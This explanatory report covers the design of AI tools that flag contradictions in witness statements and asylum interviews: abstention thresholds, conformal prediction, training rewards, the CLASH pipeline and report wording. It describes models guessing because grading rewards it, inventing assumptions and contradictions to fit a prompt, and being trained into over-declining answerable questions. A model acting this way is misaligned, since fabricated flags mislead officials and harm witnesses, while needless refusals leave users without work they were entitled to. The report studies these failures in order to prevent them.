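A tool can also refer a pair to a person. If a referral costs *C*(R), the tool should refer whenever doing so has a lower expected cost than both flagging and staying silent. With the asylum costs of 19 and 1 and a referral cost of 0.5, it would stay silent when the probability of a contradiction is below 50%, refer between 50% and about 97%, and flag only above that. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to work by Chow in 1970.

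Researchers call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of cases the tool answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the required confidence lowers coverage, and if confidence is informative, it lowers risk too. Plotting risk against coverage shows how much accuracy the tool gains by answering fewer cases. For the ten flags scored earlier, the curve is flat because the error rate is 40% whether the tool keeps all ten or only the five marked 90%.

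*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports results for a small model, Qwen-7B, on science questions. When the model answered only the 80% of questions it was most confident about, it was wrong 37% of the time using one measure of confidence, and 27% of the time when its confidence came from checking its own answers. The improvement was smaller on questions designed around common misconceptions.

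When contradictions are rare, the flags should have their own curve. In the invented figures below, the tool from the earlier example gives no answer when its confidence is low.

| Details answered | Flags | False flags | Missed contradictions | Overall error | False share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75 | 48 | 7 | 5.5% | 64% |
| 900 | 30 | 14 | 4 | 2.0% | 47% |
| 700 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.7% | 40% |

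The overall error rate falls by almost nine tenths, mostly because the tool is answering easy cases. Four in ten flags are still false.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score that reflects how bad such flags are. For a required confidence *τ*, each correct answer earns 1 − *τ*, each error loses *τ*, and declining to answer earns nothing. At the asylum threshold of 95%, the last row's six correct flags earn 0.30 and its four false ones lose 3.80, so raising no flags would have been better.

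Models often answer when they should decline. Demir gave ten models excerpts from American court opinions and asked them to pick, from a list, the holding for which the court had cited a case. In 1,670 items the right holding was missing, so the correct answer was "none of these". The six models that write text still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. The most cautious decision model, Jev, did so in 30%, but it also wrongly declined 26% of the items that had a right answer. A checking tool with the same tendency would give a verdict on "nobody" when it should say that the file doesn't settle the question.

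Requiring two models to agree can reduce errors. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if Perplexity's decision model chose the same one. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, but unnecessary referrals to a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Passing uncertain cases to another model is less promising for detecting contradictions. When Liu and colleagues tried this with their decision models, no version did better on the contradiction task than the strongest model alone.

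### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible verdicts, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. To use it on testimony, a developer would take these steps:

1. Experts label 99 pairs as contradiction, no contradiction or unsettled.
2. For each pair, the developer subtracts the probability that the tool gave to the right verdict from 1. A high score means the tool did badly.
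3. To be right 95% of the time, the developer takes the 95th of the 99 scores, counting up from the lowest. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new pair, the set contains every verdict with a score of 0.80 or less, meaning a probability of at least 20%.

The tool gave 15%, 10% and 75% for the cleaner's "nobody", so the set contains only "unsettled". It gave 57%, 38% and 5% for the call note, so that set contains both "contradiction" and "no contradiction". If the tool flags a pair only when "contradiction" is the single verdict in the set, it flags neither pair, and a person should read the call note.

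The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated model, though the model's sets may then be too large to be useful. The guarantee requires the new pair and the 99 labelled ones to be exchangeable, meaning that all orders of the 100 are equally likely. The new pair's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is at least a 95% chance that it falls within the first 95.

But this is an average over all pairs. If only 3.4% are contradictions, the sets could leave out the right verdict for every contradiction and still include it for 95% of all pairs. To limit false contradictions, the developer can calibrate on non-contradictory pairs alone. For example, the tool could flag a new pair only if its probability of contradiction is higher than that of all 333 non-contradictory pairs in a calibration set. A new non-contradictory pair has at most a 1 in 334 chance of scoring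 higher than all 333, so the false-positive rate is at most 0.3% on average. An unlucky choice of calibration pairs would give a higher rate, so this is a weaker assurance than a test of 1,000 items with no false flags.

#### Why a new kind of case can break it

A developer who calibrates a tool on police statements in English can't rely on the guarantee for interpreted asylum interviews, because the two kinds of case are not exchangeable. The tool may give higher probabilities of contradiction to interpreted answers because their wording varies more, so a larger share of honest applicants would score above the threshold.

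Even if the calibration pairs include some interpreted testimony, the guarantee doesn't apply separately to that group or to contradictions. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that no method can give an exact guarantee for every kind of case without further assumptions. A developer can calibrate separately for a few known groups, but needs enough labelled pairs from each.

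Changing the tool can also break the guarantee, even if the cases stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight models in 12 configurations, varying settings such as how random the answers were. Testing with the same settings used for calibration could substantially overstate how often the sets were right after the settings changed. A company should therefore recalibrate when it updates its model or changes its settings.

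Some methods adjust for new kinds of case. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new one. When the subject changed, its prediction sets contained the right answer more often than the standard method's did. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group a case belongs to, and its guarantee depends on how good that classifier is. Neither method can make up for a lack of relevant examples. If the labelled pairs include no interpreted testimony, experts will have to label some before anyone relies on the tool for witnesses who use interpreters.

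## Training and building a system that holds back

Raising a tool's threshold improves its flags only if the tool gives false contradictions lower probabilities than real ones. Developers can improve the probabilities by changing how they train the model. They can also build a system around the model that checks each suspected contradiction before a reader sees it.

### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

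Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose the right answer on such a test is always either "contradiction" or "no contradiction", and a model thinks there is a 60% chance that the cleaner contradicted herself when she said she spoke to "nobody". Answering "contradiction" earns 0.6 points on average, while "cannot tell" earns none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under this kind of grading, declining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

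They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who pick the version of a model with the highest scores will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
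| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made them more accurate but less likely to decline questions that had no answer. Li and Gu (2026) report in *AbstentionOPSD* that models frequently identify a missing premise in their written reasoning, then invent a convenient assumption and answer anyway. Given the cleaner's answer "nobody", a model might write that the file lacks the officer's question, assume he asked about the whole evening, and report a contradiction.

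### A reward that changes the bet

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct flag, loses *k* points for a false one, and gets 0 for declining. If the probability of a contradiction is *p*, a flag earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

| Penalty *k* | Flagging pays above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

This training score uses the cost threshold described earlier. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold and penalty in each question, so that one model can learn to answer more or less readily, as the user requires.

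Scoring for testimony also needs a penalty for wrongly saying that two passages are compatible. Suppose a correct "no contradiction" scores 1 point and a wrong one loses *m*. That answer then has a positive expected score only when *p*, the probability of a contradiction, is below 1/(1 + *m*). With a false-flag penalty of *k* = 19 and *m* = 9, the model scores best by flagging a contradiction when *p* is above 95%, answering "no contradiction" when it is below 10%, and answering "unsettled" in between. If *m* were zero, the model could answer "no contradiction" for every ambiguous pair without losing points.

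### Experiments with rewards for declining

Several groups have tried such rewards in reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and trains it to produce more like those that scored well. Their experiments show how the rewards behave, but they used factual or mathematical questions and mostly small models, so they do not show how well the rewards would work on witness statements.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions using retrieved documents. One version lost a point for any response other than the right answer. Another lost a point for a wrong answer but got 0 for declining, so *k* was 1.

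| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| −1 for declining | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| 0 for declining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

When the scoring penalized declining as much as an error, the model almost stopped declining. A neutral score for declining halved the errors and lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. Awarding half a point for declining cut errors further, to 15.8%, but right answers fell to 50.5%. The proportional loss of right answers can be larger when the model has no documents to consult. Averaged over four tests without documents, a Qwen model's errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, and its right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%.

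Another approach makes the model answer every time and state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

*y* − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, but with 10% confidence it loses only 0.01. A model that is right with probability *p*, and says so honestly, earns *p*² on average. It therefore does best by giving its most likely answer with an honest confidence.

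On questions that required combining several documents, training with this reward gave an expected calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary right-or-wrong training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 with the new reward, 0.40 with no training and 0.46 with ordinary training. An error of 0.21 is still large, so a developer who trains a model on general questions can't assume that its confidence will be reliable on testimony. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first had the model imitate written analyses of uncertainty. On other subjects, it became better calibrated but significantly less accurate.

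Some models may need very little training to abstain when they have already noticed that information is missing. Li and Gu trained models from the Qwen3 family for ten updates on a single arithmetic problem with a missing premise. The teacher for each model was a copy of the same model with instructions to abstain. The trained models abstained more appropriately on seven benchmarks, including ones on history and science. Two of them did better than versions trained on more than a thousand examples.

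#### Models that decline too much

Prompts and training can both make a model too cautious. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*, including some about features added after the models' knowledge cutoff. Telling the models to answer only from the supplied documents made them decline many answerable questions. In Wei and colleagues' study, one comparison model was trained to say "I don't know" to questions it had repeatedly failed. It declined 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems and solved 2.4%, while the model without this training solved 83.0%.

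The penalty itself can make a model stop answering questions it would usually get right. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. They tested it on 500 new questions of the easier kind. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer one fell from 100% to less than 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

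At the start of training, answering lost points on average, so each update made the model less likely to answer, even on questions it could have answered correctly. Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour. But if *P* is the chance of answering, both that pull and the effect of the reward are multiplied by *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when *P* is 50% and about 0.001 when *P* is 0.1%. Once the model has nearly stopped answering, almost nothing moves it back. Meanwhile, the average score rises towards zero because not answering loses no points, so a developer who watches only the score will see an improvement.

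When Che and colleagues removed only the rewards for the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model also collapsed and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

A detector for testimony would be especially vulnerable to this, since contradictions are rare. If 3.4% of details are contradictions and *k* is 19, flagging everything loses about 18 points per detail, so the model first learns to stop flagging. Some common training methods can also distort the penalty by rescaling the scores within each group of sampled answers. Che and colleagues show that when answers are rare, this makes a penalty of 19 work like a penalty of 1, so the model learns a threshold of 50% instead of 95%. Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1 from the start, which may be one reason their model did not collapse.

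As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose requiring an answer and a confidence level throughout training, rewarding both, and applying the threshold only when people use the model. The reward for a correct answer has to outweigh the reward for calibration. Otherwise, a model that is right 30% of the time could score better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With this method, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The experiments used one family of models and short factual questions, but for testimony the method has the practical advantage that a defence lawyer and an asylum official could use the same model with different thresholds.

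### What the training examples should contain

How well a reward works depends on the examples it scores. If every training file contains a planted contradiction, a model can earn the full reward by always reporting one. It learns to expect a contradiction in whatever it reads because it is never penalized for reporting one in consistent testimony.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from mathematics. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge whether solutions were correct. Most of the training solutions were wrong, and the model learned to call every solution wrong. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) tested five mixtures of right and wrong student answers, and an even mixture also gave the best average score, though the differences were small. The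 even mixture scored 39.9%, compared with 36.8% for all wrong answers and 38.6% for all right ones.

Developers can repeat the consistent examples if they have too few. For *LEDGE* (2026), a system that corrects computer-generated pictures, only 191 of 1,530 training images needed no correction, so the researchers used each of those three times. But a model trained on an even mixture will expect half of all pairs to conflict, so its probabilities need the base-rate correction before anyone applies them to a real file.

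#### Matched examples

Consistent training files need to resemble the contradictory ones. Otherwise, a model could learn to rely on slightly odd wording in planted sentences, or on topics that tend to appear with contradictions. Matched examples prevent this by using the same two statements in both files and changing only the fact that reconciles them. Damani and colleagues similarly removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer a question.

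| The two statements | Contradiction | No contradiction | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody"; later, "I spoke to the guard" | The officer asked whether she spoke to anyone at all, even to say good night | He asked whether she spoke to anyone near the van | The file lacks his question |
| "I was at home all evening"; his phone was at the station at 20:00 | He says he had the phone with him all evening | His daughter says she borrowed it | Nobody says who had it |
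| "The gate was locked at six"; "It was open at ten past" | A guard stood there throughout and says nobody touched it | The caretaker opened it at five past | Nobody was watching it |

A model that gives the same verdict across a row has not used the reconciling fact.

#### Hard negatives and real files

Hard negatives, such as "about nine" beside a log entry of 21:14, teach a model that two accounts can differ without conflicting. Unrelated passages teach it much less. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a model trained to compare answers as a way of measuring uncertainty. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.705 when the contrasting examples came from different questions and 0.759 when they were wrong answers to the same question. The model could often separate answers to different questions by topic alone.

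The labels have to be right, but examples chosen because they are confusing are harder to label. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) examined data for training search engines and found that in one collection, up to 56% of the examples included a relevant passage marked as irrelevant. Making the same mistake with testimony would mean labeling a real contradiction as harmless, which would train the model to overlook others like it.

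Developers need real case files as well as invented ones, because real files contain interruptions, half-finished answers and several people called "he", which invented examples tend to leave out. The experts who label the files should include people used to defending witnesses. Training on planted mistakes may also help less than developers hope. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that small models did not learn to correct themselves from worked solutions with planted errors, even though 80% of the examples were clean.

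Yang and colleagues showed a small model the correct solution, had it explain why each attempt was right or wrong, and kept only the explanations that reached the true verdict. A developer could use expert labels to filter explanations of testimony in the same way, which would get more use out of expensive expert time. Someone should still read a sample, because an explanation can reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

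### Building the system in stages

Even a well-trained model does badly if it has to do everything at once. Sami and colleagues asked models to read a whole workplace policy and list its contradictions. The models found more than 90% of the planted ones, but fewer than 14% of their flags were correct. A staged system divides the work:

1. **Find candidates broadly.** The system collects every pair that might conflict, including pairs with no words in common. At this point a false candidate costs only computing time, whereas a missed pair is lost for good.
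2. **Verify each pair with its surroundings.** A model sees the two passages along with the questions that prompted them and the sentences on either side. It judges one pair at a time.
3. **Check the quotations mechanically.** Ordinary software confirms that the quoted words are in the source and belong to the right speaker.
4. **Look for a reading that reconciles them.** The system asks what would have to be true for both passages to hold, and whether anything in the file supports it.
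5. **Allow "no contradiction".** Each pair can end as a contradiction, no contradiction or unsettled, and the final list can be empty.

The instructions for judging a pair can define "conflict." *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of how models compare two narratives, uses a prompt that allows "conflict" only if both sentences concern the same specific fact and cannot both be true. This rule would exclude the van and its ladder if the model followed it.

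Every stage that removes false flags can also remove correct ones. If the search finds 92% of contradictions and each of three later checks keeps 95% of those it receives, the system reports 0.92 × 0.95³, or 79%, of them. Adding checks without measuring this loss can make a system look more reliable even as it misses more contradictions.

### CLASH

CLASH, which Sami and colleagues built, is a detailed test of this design, with a broad search and a verifier that reads context. The main test used the local-government policies with 100 planted contradictions, 51 within single documents and 49 between documents.

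To begin the search, a model writes a sentence about what each clause does and whom it applies to. For "The supervisor shall approve all requests", it might write that the clause concerns holiday leave. On a second collection, 43 regulations and policies from the University of South Florida, the first 20 search results included a correct clause for 98% of planted contradictions with these notes, up from 74% without them.

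CLASH also has a model write an imaginary clause that would contradict the real one, and moves clauses similar to the imaginary one up the results. This could help with testimony, because the imagined "she entered the building again" is closer to a door log than the actual statement, "I did not go back in." The note added to the log entry would have to say that a badge registered to the cleaner was used to enter, because writing that she entered would assume that she was using it.

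The search reduced about 1.5 million possible pairs to 31,000. A cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, then screened them with instructions to keep any uncertain pair. That left 490 pairs, including 92 of the 100 planted contradictions. A stronger model judged each remaining pair, either alone or with the five clauses before and after each passage.

| Verifier and documents | False flags, alone | False flags, with context | Correct flags, alone | Correct flags, with context |
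|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, local government | 29 | 5 | 81 | 76 |
| Mistral Large 3.2, local government | 48 | 19 | 77 | 71 |
| Phi-4, local government | 214 | 9 | 92 | 65 |
| GPT-5.1, university | 29 | 6 | 43 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, university | 46 | 44 | 40 | 41 |

For GPT-5.1, adding context removed 24 of 29 false flags on the local-government policies, but also removed five correct ones. On the university's regulations, it removed no correct flags. Policies often state a general rule in one clause and an exception in the next, so a rule read alone can seem to conflict with something elsewhere. Llama 4 Maverick gained almost nothing from context on the university's regulations, so supplying context does not guarantee that a model will use it well.

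The penalty *k* determines whether the trade is worthwhile. On the local-government test, GPT-5.1 scores 81 − 29*k* without context and 76 − 5*k* with it, so context helps when *k* is above about 0.2. The defence lawyer who would accept a flag with a 5% chance of being a real contradiction has a *k* of about 0.05, so she would do slightly better without context. For the asylum official with a *k* of 19, even the version with context scores −19, worse than raising no flags.

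More context sometimes made results worse. When Llama 4 Maverick was given ten clauses on each side instead of one, its recall on the local-government policies fell from 76% to 62%. Letting the verifier search the documents also worsened its results. One reason, according to Sami and colleagues, is that the wider search supplied unrelated information, which the model used to explain away real conflicts. Thakur and colleagues found that in 30 of 40 configurations, models that could request more documents became less likely to report that the answer was missing.

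CLASH also found five contradictions that nobody had planted. Two were in 750 pages of US defence department personnel policies, including rules that gave hiring priority to different groups. Four models voted on each candidate contradiction, and people then compared those that passed with the original text.

#### From workplace policies to testimony

The fall from 29 false flags to five is a good reason to give a testimony checker the surrounding text, but it doesn't predict how many false flags would remain in testimony. CLASH looks for rules that nobody could obey at the same time, whereas testimony describes what happened. Policy writers also choose their words to be consistent, and they tend to put exceptions next to the rules they modify.

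A witness's exception may be much further away. Reading five sentences on either side would be enough to find "except to collect my son", and probably the officer's question about the van. It would miss that a colleague borrowed the cleaner's badge if only the colleague's own statement, 200 pages later, mentions it. The system would need to search specifically for who had the badge, as a broad search could bring in irrelevant excuses.

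CLASH was also weaker at comparing documents with each other, which is most of the work with testimony. On the local-government policies, the verifiers found 82% to 94% of contradictions within a document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. The policies were all in English, most of the contradictions were planted, and the count of false flags left out some pairings of planted clauses with unrelated ones. A developer would have to repeat the comparison on real statements, with and without context, before quoting any rate for witnesses.

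### When caution hides a real conflict

Suppose a man is on trial for an assault outside a bar at 23:00, and the main prosecution witness says he saw it. A clocking-in record shows the witness's card was used at a warehouse ten miles away at 22:55. A very cautious system might not flag the conflict because a colleague may have used the card, just as someone may have used the cleaner's badge. The defence would then never learn of a record that could clear the defendant.

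Someone may have borrowed the card, so the system should not call this a contradiction. It should still show the pair, because one call to the warehouse might settle the matter. A system should dismiss a pair only if the ordinary meaning of the words or evidence in the file reconciles it. If the reconciling fact is merely possible, the pair should stay on the list as unsettled.

In CLASH, GPT-5.1 with context missed 24 of the 100 contradictions planted in the local-government policies. Eight never reached the model, and it rejected the other 16, usually by treating the two clauses as governing different situations. A similar error with testimony would be to assume, without evidence, that two witnesses were describing different evenings.

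If a single score penalizes false flags heavily, a tool that never flags anything can outscore one that finds most of the contradictions. Developers should therefore set a minimum recall alongside the limit on false flags, and report how often the system answers "unsettled" when experts agree there is a contradiction.

Che and colleagues' method of forcing an answer tests directly whether a system is too cautious. Testers can take the pairs that the system labeled unsettled, make it choose between "contradiction" and "no contradiction", and compare its choices with the experts' labels. If the experts found the evidence clear and nearly all the forced choices match their labels, the system could have answered these pairs correctly, and its threshold or training is too strict.

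Testers can use matched examples to check whether the system's innocent explanations for discrepancies depend on evidence. If the witness adds that he kept his card with him all night, the verdict on the warehouse record should change from unsettled to contradiction. If the file shows that a colleague borrowed the card the week before, the verdict should stay unsettled, because that doesn't establish who had the card on the night of the assault. Testers should also present the same statements once as a prosecution witness's and once as a defence witness's. A system that finds innocent explanations for only one side is biased, even if its average error rate is low.

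Reading a random sample of dismissed pairs gives only a rough limit on how many contradictions the system missed. If experts read 300 of 30,000 dismissed pairs and find no contradictions, the 95% upper bound on the share that are contradictions is about 1%, so the system could still have missed as many as 300. Planted contradictions measure misses better, because testers know how many there are and can record the stage at which the system drops each one it misses. They should include subtle conflicts between documents, worded as real witnesses speak, since a cautious system is most likely to explain those away.

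## How to report an ambiguous finding

When a system can't tell whether two passages conflict, it still has to describe them to a lawyer, a police officer or an asylum official. That reader needs to know why the passages might conflict, why they might not, and what to do next.

### A bad report and a better one

The cleaner's first statement that she spoke to "nobody" and her later remark about the guard make a useful example, because her file doesn't settle whether they conflict. A careless tool might write:

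> Contradiction found. Confidence: 91%. The witness lied about her contact with the guard. She claimed that she spoke to nobody all evening and failed to mention him. Three weeks later she contradicted herself and admitted speaking to him.

A better report on the same pair could look like this (the page numbers and some other particulars are invented):

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | Unsettled, because the file does not contain the question that "nobody" answered |
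| First passage | "I spoke to nobody." First statement, page 2, line 14 |
| Second passage | "I spoke to the guard on my way out." Second interview, page 5, line 3 |
| How each record was made | An officer wrote the first statement after an interview, and she signed it. Software transcribed the second interview, and nobody has checked the transcript against the audio |
| They conflict if | The officer asked whether she spoke to anyone at all that evening |
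| They agree if | He asked only about people near the van, or she did not count a "good night" as speaking |
| What would settle it | The recording of the first interview |
| Question for the witness | "Who, if anyone, did you speak to that evening?" Then show her both passages and ask her about them |

A bad report gives a verdict the evidence doesn't support and a confidence level the reader can't check. A developer who has measured precision on similar files should report that figure instead.

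The bad report also contains no quotations, so a reader can easily miss that the tool added the words "all evening". Those words present one possible meaning of her answer as something she said. If the report gives the exact words and their location, a reader can check the surrounding sentences.

The row on how the records were made matters because "nobody" may not be the cleaner's word. Officers often change what a witness said when they write it down, and this officer may have shortened "nobody, really, just the guard" to "nobody".

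Listing the readings shows the lawyer what she would have to rule out before calling the pair a contradiction. The tool should include only reasonable readings, and sometimes none will reconcile the passages. For the call note that has the cleaner leaving at eight, the row "They agree if" should read "No reasonable reading found". The report should still mention that a call handler wrote the note and may have misheard her.

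The suggested question is open, so it doesn't give her an answer. "Did you mean nobody near the van?" would give a liar an excuse, and an honest witness might accept the explanation without remembering whether it was true. Asking before showing her the passages also helps, because differences between liars and truth-tellers tend to be larger when evidence is disclosed late.

A full table for every difference would make a long file unreadable. Added details, such as the ladder, can go in a separate list labeled as such, with one line each.

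### Words that claim too much

Several common words in such reports assert things that a comparison of two texts can't establish.

| Wording | What it asserts | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "She lied" | She knew the statement was false and meant to deceive | "The passages differ on whether she spoke to anyone" |
| "She contradicted herself" | Both statements are hers, and no reasonable reading reconciles them | "The passages may conflict, depending on the officer's question" |
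| "She failed to mention the ladder" | She should have mentioned it | "The first statement does not mention a ladder" |
| "She admitted speaking to the guard" | She had been hiding it | "She said that she spoke to the guard" |
| "She changed her story" | She replaced one version with another | "She added a detail" |
| "She went back in at 21:40" | She was the person using her badge | "The log shows her badge entering at 21:40" |

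The phrase "failed to mention" implies that the person is at fault for the omission. But the interviewer may have caused it, since CREST lists a change of interviewer or interview style among the reasons people leave things out. Trauma can also cause omissions. Herlihy and Turner describe British immigration judges who assumed that a rape survivor could tell an official about the rape at the first interview. They review research that links difficulty disclosing such experiences to shame, dissociation and the avoidance symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

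The phrase "changed her story" suggests that the first version was the true one. Herlihy and Turner explain how this assumption can harm rape survivors who are willing to testify. Some are advised not to have therapy before the trial, in case a therapist's questions change their account.

Even the word "inconsistent" needs care in U.S. federal courts because, under an amendment the Supreme Court adopted, it helps determine whether an earlier statement can serve as proof. The judge decides whether a statement meets that test. If a tool applies the label "inconsistent" to every detail that first appears in a later account, a lawyer could mistake that label for a legal conclusion when the tool has only found a difference.

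### The witness's chance to explain

Sometimes only the witness knows why two accounts differ. The woman who first said a sexual assault happened on Tuesday and later said Monday had been repeating the police record, but the researcher learned this only by asking her about the difference. A program comparing her two interviews could not have found this explanation without the police record, and even with it, the program would have been guessing.

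American law gives witnesses such a chance. *Rule 613. Witness's Prior Statement*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, used to allow outside evidence of a witness's earlier inconsistent statement as long as the witness could explain or deny the statement at some point. Since December 2024, the witness must have that opportunity before the evidence is admitted. Some states have made the same change, including North Dakota, on 1 March 2026 according to North Dakota Courts.

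The witness's right to deny making the statement is as useful as the right to explain it. The cleaner could testify that she never told the officer "nobody", and the lawyer will be ready for that answer if the report shows who wrote the statement.

A judge can make exceptions to the rule, and it doesn't cover an opposing party's own statements. If the cleaner were the defendant, the prosecution could introduce her first statement without asking her about it beforehand.

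In England and other common-law countries, the equivalent rule comes from the House of Lords' 1893 decision in *Browne v Dunn*. Browne argued that a document retaining Dunn as a solicitor was a sham, meant only to annoy and injure him. According to the case report, people who had signed the document testified that they really had employed Dunn. Browne's side did not cross-examine some of them at all.

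Lord Herschell thought it unfair to leave a witness's evidence unchallenged and then argue that the witness should not be believed, when it was too late for him to respond. A lawyer who intends to impeach a witness must first give him "an opportunity of making any explanation which is open to him". Herschell considered this more than professional etiquette, calling it "essential to fair play and fair dealing with witnesses".

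Under this principle, a lawyer can't run the cleaner's testimony through a tool after she has left the witness box and save the results for the closing speech. The tool has to produce its list while someone can still question her. The rule also helps the other side, who learn that the lawyer disputes her account and can look for more evidence, such as the recording of her first interview.

Both rules apply at trial, so neither helps a witness whom the police stop believing before then. An investigator who receives a flag should therefore ask the witness about it before deciding that she is unreliable, and record her answer beside the two passages.

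#### Asylum interviews

An asylum applicant may need the chance to explain even more, because there is often no other evidence to check. Herlihy and Turner point out that states rarely publish evidence of the torture they carry out, and few refugees arrive with documents that prove their claims. In its handbook, UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, expects the applicant to supply the relevant facts in the first place. If two of his answers differ, he may be the only person who can say why.

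One of Herlihy and Turner's examples shows how a real conflict can have more than one possible cause. A man said he faced persecution for his sexuality in a country where homosexuality was illegal. His sponsor, a British citizen, said the two had slept together, and the man denied it. The judge recorded the difference as a point against him. Herlihy and Turner treat the case as a question about communication between cultures, including whether everyone in the courtroom understood the same rules of conversation. The man may have been ashamed to answer in public, or may have understood the question differently. A tool could correctly report that the two accounts conflict without being able to determine which explanation was right.

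An official who plans to rely on a discrepancy should put it to the applicant before making the decision, show or read out both passages, and provide an interpreter where needed. The way interviews are conducted may need to change first. UNHCR's *Asylum Interviews in the UK* (2026), an audit based on observed interviews, case files and discussions with staff, found room for improvement in interview technique, credibility assessment and the use of interpreters. The Home Office accepted seven of its ten recommendations in full and the other three in part.

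### Whether a human check is enough

Having a human make every decision is a common response to worries about false flags, and it protects against them only to the extent that the human rejects them.

Take the tool that raises 27 correct flags and 48 false ones. If a reviewer keeps all the correct flags and rejects a share *s* of the false ones, the precision after the review is

27 / (27 + 48(1 − *s*))

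| Share of false flags rejected | Precision after review |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 94% | 90% |

A reviewer who catches half of the tool's false flags still passes on a list in which almost half the flags are wrong. To reach 90% precision, she has to reject about 45 of the 48 false flags and keep all the correct ones.

Experiments on related tasks give little reason to expect reviewers to do this well. People can accept a machine's output too readily, which researchers call automation bias, or overrule it when it is right, as they did in the study of weekly plans. They may also notice a weakness and do nothing about it, like the police supervisors who rated AI-drafted reports as less accurate but approved them just as often.

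*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that AI advice can also help, but none of these experiments asked people to check contradictions in testimony. That task gives a reviewer two passages she can read for herself, which a lie detector's score does not.

Showing her the tool's confidence may not improve her judgement much. Helm and Chen's experiment gave people accuracy figures for different levels of confidence, and the figures did not help them, though they were about witnesses rather than software.

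Links to the sources have a clearer benefit, at least for catching mistakes. The investigators who received a false "confession" from Longeye dismissed it after listening to fifteen seconds of audio. In the Home Office's pilot of AI interview summaries, some officials complained that they lost time because the summaries lacked references. But sources don't make a flag correct, and a long list of them can make a weak flag look well supported. On ContraDoc, GPT-4o quoted slightly more sentences when it wrongly flagged a consistent document than when it was right.

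The order in which a reviewer sees things may matter too. A tool could show her the two passages and their context, then prompt her to write down any reading that reconciles them before it shows its verdict. This would take longer, but it would at least stop the verdict from influencing her first reading.

An organisation that relies on human review should test its reviewers, for example by mixing known false contradictions into the tool's output without telling the reviewers which they are. If a reviewer rejects all of 50 such flags, the 95% upper bound on the share she accepts is about 6%, which is just enough to support the 94% in the table. The test should also include real contradictions, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything.

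### Disclosure to the other side

An American lawyer who questions a witness about an earlier statement must, on request, show the statement to the opposing lawyer or disclose its contents. The same rule, as printed in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, gives the witness her chance to explain. The duty to disclose covers the statement, so it doesn't by itself give the other side the software's report.

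Prosecutors have a *Brady* duty to share evidence that casts doubt on a witness. A tool should label a conflict like the one with the warehouse record "unsettled", but that label does not justify withholding the record from the defence.

Police and prosecutors should also disclose how they obtained a flag that influenced the case. They should give the tool and its version, the exact prompt, the documents it searched, and everything it reported about the witness, including pairs of statements that it or a reviewer dismissed. A prompt such as "find the three contradictions" would give the defence good reason to question the results, because the tool may have invented a contradiction to reach three. The dismissed pairs could show that reviewers accepted innocent explanations only for witnesses on their own side.

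Defence lawyers have a better argument for keeping their reports private. A list of unsettled points and suggested questions shows how they plan to run the case, and the passages they use in court will be open to challenge anyway.

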